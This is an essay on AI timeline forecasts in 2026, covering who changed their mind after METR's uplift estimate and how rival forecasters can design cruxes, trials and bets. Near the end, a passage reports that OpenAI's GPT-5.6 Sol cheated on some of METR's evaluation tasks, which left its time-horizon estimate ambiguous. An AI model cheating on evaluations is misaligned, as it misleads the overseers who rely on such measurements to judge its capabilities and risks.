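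On November 13 Patel announced that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Now he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months", according to Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that he also expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he gave was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, though he had been stressing a different obstacle.

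In the mid-2026 interview, Patel had already named progress in mathematics as an indicator of what was going to happen in other fields. But he had also just agreed that olympiad gold was weaker evidence of general ability than he once thought. To treat harder mathematics as strong evidence about AI research, he needs a reason to think the two are alike. One possible reason is that answers in both can be checked fairly quickly, with a proof checker in mathematics and a test run in AI research. That supports a forecast of faster AI research better than a forecast of expert ability in every field by 2030, because many real-world tasks are hard to turn into training exercises, as Patel and Sanderson also discussed.

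METR may have made Patel more confident, but it can't have started his change of mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz counts him among people revising their timelines in response to METR. But three weeks before METR published, Patel had said that systems matching humans in all cognitive domains were "a couple years away", in an interview quoted by Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). He also described someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, because of inside information they couldn't discuss.

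### People who moved less

Mowshowitz made only minor changes after METR's assessment and thought that people who made major changes should have made them months earlier. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz's lack of surprise could be hindsight bias, but that estimate was public, and anyone who had accepted it would have learned little from the later figure of 1.9. Mowshowitz, who was already alarmed, also put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project did.

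Ege Erdil, who had argued for timelines of several decades, still expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and Eli Lifland disagree about how much benchmarks show, and someone who distrusts benchmarks has good reason to react less to METR's estimate, which rests largely on them.

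Erdil's view and the project's use slightly different definitions, but they are close enough to compare on one near event. The middle of the project's range is a 50% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Erdil can give this at most about 20%, having given that figure for a period one year longer. If it happened, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should raise their probability for the project's view from 50% to at least 71%. If it didn't, they should lower it to 38% or a little less. Few disputes about AI timelines offer a test this informative within 13 months.

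In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that other people should update in the opposite direction. Naam compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their employees' real work, and finds that the work is messier, and AI's abilities far lower, than benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than "AI 2027" or METR's trend would have predicted.

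OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's side can point out that the agents still fail at more than half of these tasks, and the other side can reply that the success rate doubled in seven months. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic and only well-specified tasks. Naam's view and METR's estimate could therefore both be right. Similar data from Anthropic on messy work would help to show whether the acceleration extends to the tasks Naam cares about.

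### What did the work?

Cruxes named in advance explain less of the change in people's views than one might hope. They explain the most for the AI Futures Project, which had built its forecasts around uplift. Paul Christiano said in 2022 that an olympiad gold would shorten his timelines, but only moderately. By November 2026 he saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, a far bigger shift than a gold medal could account for. In his case and probably Patel's, results seem to have accumulated until the old view became hard to hold.

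The fact that the numbers came from METR may have mattered almost as much as the numbers themselves. Mowshowitz asks, with some exasperation, why people needed METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them. A fair answer is that those companies, unlike METR, profit from seeming close to a breakthrough. Similarly, both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had expected to learn most from people like themselves.

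That makes it a mistake to count each person who changed their mind as separate evidence. The people who fear an AI takeover are a small circle, as Mother Jones points out (Cotra and Christiano are married), and many of them were reacting to the same document. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November. If Sentinel relied on the same evidence, its revision suggests that the evidence is persuasive but gives no further reason to believe it.

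People who publicly change their minds are also a selected sample. A podcaster who drops a long-held view is more likely to publish an essay about it than a forecaster who reads METR's assessment and stays at 2040. Nobody has reported how many people read the assessment and kept their forecasts. A fair count would need a group chosen before November, including sceptics, with forecasts recorded before and after.

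People's stated reasons need similar care, because people may come up with them after changing their minds. To explain Patel's change of mind, his essay points to mathematics, Mowshowitz points to METR, and the October interview points to a conversation with an insider. All three may have contributed, and Patel may not know how much each mattered.

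## How should a forecast be written so that its outcome can change minds?

Patel and the others who changed their minds in 2026 would have been easier to learn from if they had written down beforehand what each possible result would do to their forecasts. Two people who disagree can do this together:

1. Each writes a causal story, a short account of how events lead from today to their answer to the main question.
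2. They find the earliest point where the stories diverge.
3. They draft a forecasting question about that point, with a deadline and a source for the answer.
4. Working separately, each writes down their probability of a yes, and what they would think about the main question after a yes and after a no.
5. If neither answer would move anyone much, they redraft the question or drop it.
6. They record the auxiliary assumptions behind their numbers, and the excuses each of them might make after losing.
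7. They name a judge, and a date on which both will publish their new probabilities.

Nobody seems to have tested these steps as a package, though each guards against something that has gone wrong in a real dispute.

### From lines of code to research results

Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will outperform the best human researchers by 2032, and B thinks there is a 10% chance. A suggests a forecast that AI will write most of the code at a leading laboratory by the end of 2027. B immediately agrees that it will, which suggests that the outcome won't change B's mind. AI already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that the amount of code there is still rising exponentially, and the company has built its own replacement for the code-hosting site GitHub to cope with it. None of this has changed B's mind about 2032.

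In both A's and B's stories, AI takes over the coding. They differ over whether the same researchers with the same chips then get much more research done. In A's story they do, because AI also takes over designing and running experiments, and the resulting discoveries make the next AI better at all of this work. In B's story, researchers spend their days checking the AI's work, waiting for experiments and deciding which ones should get scarce computing power, and the laboratory gets much faster only by hiring more people or buying more chips.

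A laboratory's ordinary records can't easily answer this, because its staff and computing power keep growing. METR had to guess how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. In January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra used a thought experiment instead. AI research would count as almost fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. No company will try that, but one could take its best AI away from a few teams for a few weeks. A and B therefore write:

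> By June 30, 2027, will a randomized trial at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI find that research teams using the company's best AI finish projects at least twice as fast as teams using only AI from before 2025?

Every team has the same number of researchers and the same computing budget, which includes the computing power needed to run the AI. Otherwise, teams with better AI would also get more computing power. An outside evaluator chooses the projects, and reviewers who don't know which team did the work decide when each project is finished. If no company runs a trial, the question is void rather than counted as a no, because A and B would learn only about the companies' priorities.

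They settle on "twice as fast" after trying other thresholds. The probabilities below are invented, and the expected gap is calculated using a compromise between A's and B's probabilities of a yes. VOI and VOD would give a fuller comparison, but the gap in points is enough here.

| Question | Probability of a yes (A / B) | A's main forecast after yes / no | B's main forecast after yes / no | Expected gap |
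|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code | 97% / 95% | 60.5% / 44% | 10.2% / 6% | 50 points |
| Teams are 1.25 times as fast | 95% / 80% | 62% / 22% | 12% / 2% | 47 points |
| Teams are twice as fast | 60% / 20% | 80% / 30% | 40% / 2.5% | 32 points |
| Teams are ten times as fast | 10% / 1% | 96% / 56% | 80% / 9% | 46 points |

The question about code would leave them 50 points apart, where they started. Both expect teams to be at least a quarter faster, and neither expects them to be ten times as fast, so those thresholds would narrow the gap only slightly. With "twice as fast", A expects the gap to shrink to 35 points and B expects 30.

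Both assume that results from projects lasting a few weeks carry over to research that takes years. B has doubts about this, which is one reason a yes would take B only to 40%. They write that down, and then the excuses:

| Likely excuse | Who would make it | What they agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "The projects were too tidy." | B, after a yes | Half the projects have goals that only people can judge |
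| "The other teams had forgotten how to work without good AI." | B, after a yes | Those teams practise with the old tools for a month first |
| "A much better model came out during the trial." | A, after a no | They will accept one repeat with the new model, and no more |
| "The experiments took up most of the time." | A, after a no | This doesn't excuse A, because it is B's story |

Finally, they choose a judge for unclear cases and promise to publish new probabilities by July 31, 2027, so anyone can compare their updates with the numbers they wrote down.

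### Who could supply the data?

The companies may refuse to run such a trial. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. These five bear on A and B's dispute:

| Measure | Who could supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Companies or outside researchers | Costly, and results depend on the tasks and people chosen |
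| Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score | Companies | Doesn't show whether AI caused the fall |
| How researchers divide their time | Companies, using tracking software | Raises privacy concerns, and priorities can change for other reasons |
| Number of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using sites such as LinkedIn | May stay high until automation is nearly complete |
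| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, by surveying staff | Subjective, and reveals company strategy |

The number of researchers a company employs is a poor crux, even though a fall would be dramatic. Until AI can do everything, it makes the remaining human work more valuable, so a company could be close to full automation and still be hiring. If A and B both expect the number to hold steady through 2027, neither would learn much if it did.

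Narayanan told Cotra what kind of deference to AI would change his views, and the measure of high-stakes decisions comes closest to tracking it. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for it and perhaps release only industry-wide totals.

Evaluators working inside the companies could be another source. The accord technology leaders signed at the White House in September calls for them, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188*. If A and B had agreed on their question beforehand, such an evaluator could examine everything and publish only a yes or no. The company would have little to redact, but A and B would have to trust the evaluator completely.

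### The least impressive feat

Some people can't say where their expectations differ from their opponent's because they haven't worked out what they expect. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years.

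After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that a robot would not empty a dishwasher without breaking any dishes. The other predicted that AI, then scoring 50 to 60% on Winograd schemas, the sentences about trophies and suitcases that Levesque had proposed as a test, would not reach 80 or 90%. Within months a system reached about 70%. The second forecast probably held, but not for long, because language models passed 90% in 2019.

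Yudkowsky's request for the *least* impressive feat matters because, of all the feats a sceptic rules out, believers in fast progress are most likely to disagree about that one. A sceptic who is sure that AI won't make a Nobel-calibre discovery within two years risks very little, because many believers would agree. Believers can take the same test in reverse by naming the most impressive thing they are very confident AI will do within two years.

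Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of progress. He argued that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name something that will be impossible in two. But people can know that January will be colder than July without knowing next Tuesday's weather. The panellists also had to answer in public, in front of Demis Hassabis, whose company might then have achieved whatever they named. Still, they had sounded very sure about the distant future and had no checkable short-term forecast ready.

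Even excellent judges can misjudge what AI will soon be able to do. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis the next month.

### Easy to specify, easy for AI

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come close to taking Yudkowsky's test in both directions. In January she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

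| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
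| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had also given some extreme outcomes a small chance in 2026, including 10% for the nearly full automation of AI research and 5% for AI that beats the leading human expert in every field. In August she didn't think the early milestones were a reason to mechanically raise these figures, partly because she had chosen the milestone tasks in part for being easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

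The main trade-off in writing forecasts is that a task with a clear test of success is easy to judge, but developers can also train AI on that test. Success is then weaker evidence about how AI will do on work that has no such test, which is largely what A and B disagree about. Cotra's results fit this pattern. AI was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and it was nowhere near being able to organize a wedding.

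Whether Cotra was right to leave the 10% unchanged depends on numbers she didn't publish. Suppose she had given the mathematics paper an 80% chance if AI research became almost fully automated in 2026, and 13% otherwise. With her 10% for automation, these give the 20% she stated for the paper. If she counted the paper as done, the 10% should then rise to 40%. If the two figures had been 30% and 19%, it should rise only to 15%. AI's failure to organize a wedding would lower the figure somewhat. People Cotra respects had more to learn from the results than she did, since she says they told her in January that her forecasts were too bullish.

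The forecast about a mathematics paper was also less clearly specified than it looked. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that computers had checked. But Cotra's task was to write a paper, and several people told her that AI couldn't explain its results well enough for a journal. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast in spirit. By then the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet against AI on much the same question, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Litt had set out in 2025 to counter exaggerated claims about AI, so his concession was stronger evidence than the same verdict from a believer.

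### Settling messier questions

A and B can use a task with no clear test if they agree on who will judge it. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage let a panel they both accept judge their ten tasks. The panel may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Ten separate systems, one for each task, would not count.

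Even so, they had to clarify the rules. The task of turning written proofs into a form a computer can check now requires success on 20 papers out of 20, and it covers only proofs that build on results already in formal libraries or close to them. They also added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the 10-to-1 odds, which would have been unnecessary if he had stated a probability.

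Their threshold wastes information. They say four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two require expert skill, and four test the limits of the most proficient people, such as writing Pulitzer-calibre books. Brundage needs eight to win, so he would lose even if AI did all six of the easier tasks and one of the hardest. Both agree that eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they don't say what they would conclude from seven, or from two. They could learn more from the same list if each gave a probability for every possible total and said how each total would change his view.

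In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Gary Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. But the bet depends on what AI could do at a reasonable cost, so the judges might count a task that nobody has shown AI doing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't count as the Nobel-calibre discovery, because the terms allow "little or no human involvement" and Alpöge guided the work.

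Judging takes time, and judges can disagree. Two AI models that helped Cotra score her forecasts disagreed about the birthday party. One judged it likely that AI had organized one somewhere without anyone reporting it, and the other judged it unlikely.

Using several indicators helps when one of them becomes unreliable. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model had cheated on some tasks, as Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of the year had been 24 hours, so the answer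 to a yes-or-no question at that threshold could have depended on how METR counted cheating.

Requiring two out of three indicators to agree would protect a question from one bad measurement, but not from a fault that all three share. OpenAI abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February because many of its problems were faulty and models had seen the answers. It recommended a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July because about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too. Using both benchmarks as separate indicators would have given a forecast little extra protection.

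Field experiments address the trade-off more directly, because they produce a clear result from messy work. Researchers could test whether AI can organize a child's birthday party by giving agents a budget and having them organize 20. A wedding would be a better crux, because planning one is among the feats Narayanan said would convince him. Researchers could find a dozen willing couples, put a human planner on call and count how often the planner has to step in. The two sides would only have to agree beforehand on how many interventions count as failure.

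### Late evidence, or none

Some views may make no distinctive prediction before the decisive event. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that every sign short of AGI itself would be open to dispute, like smoke coming from under a door. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan describes a way to bet against such a view. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. If we ignore interest, Colburn should accept this only if he thinks the world is at least as likely as not to end before then. But people may also accept a small bet to make a point, and nothing is likely to settle this one before 2030 except the end of the world, which would leave no one to collect.

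Benchmark records can't support a view that makes no distinctive prediction. But people may be too quick to assume that their own view makes none. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, Freddie deBoer refuses to take predictions about AI seriously and wants to see what it can do now. Yet he was offering a three-year wager, and to write its terms he had to decide which events would count as losing.

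Good evidence may also arrive too late. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, so a trial with results due in June might leave little time to act on them. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking people what would convince them that AGI was near and how much warning that evidence would give. A and B could also ask about warning time in their fourth step, and prefer a question that resolves in March to one that would provide stronger evidence but resolves in December.

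A and B should also check whether they need to agree at all. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would avert a $20 million loss if AI outperforms the best researchers by 2032. It is worth taking if the chance of this is above 5%, so A, who puts the chance at 60%, and B, who puts it at 10%, should both pay for it today. They need a crux only for measures that are worth taking at 60% but not at 10%. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers saw an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it now.

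The bluntest objection is that forecasting isn't worth the money. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time) have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It argues that they can point to families lifted out of poverty and hens living outside cages, but not to important decisions that forecasts improved. Asked for examples, one reader replied that prices in prediction markets on nuclear war had set the threshold for evacuating a conference venue and the number of emergency bags to keep there. The essay's author found this interesting but was not persuaded.

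This is a strong objection to collecting thousands of probabilities that nobody uses. It has less force against A and B, who can write down their stories and numbers with almost no effort. Their trial would be expensive, but an AI company that spends billions of dollars on research has its own reasons to want the answer. The essay's advice to start with a problem and then look for a tool still applies to A and B. Before asking a laboratory to take its best AI away from working researchers, they should be able to name a decision that the result would change.
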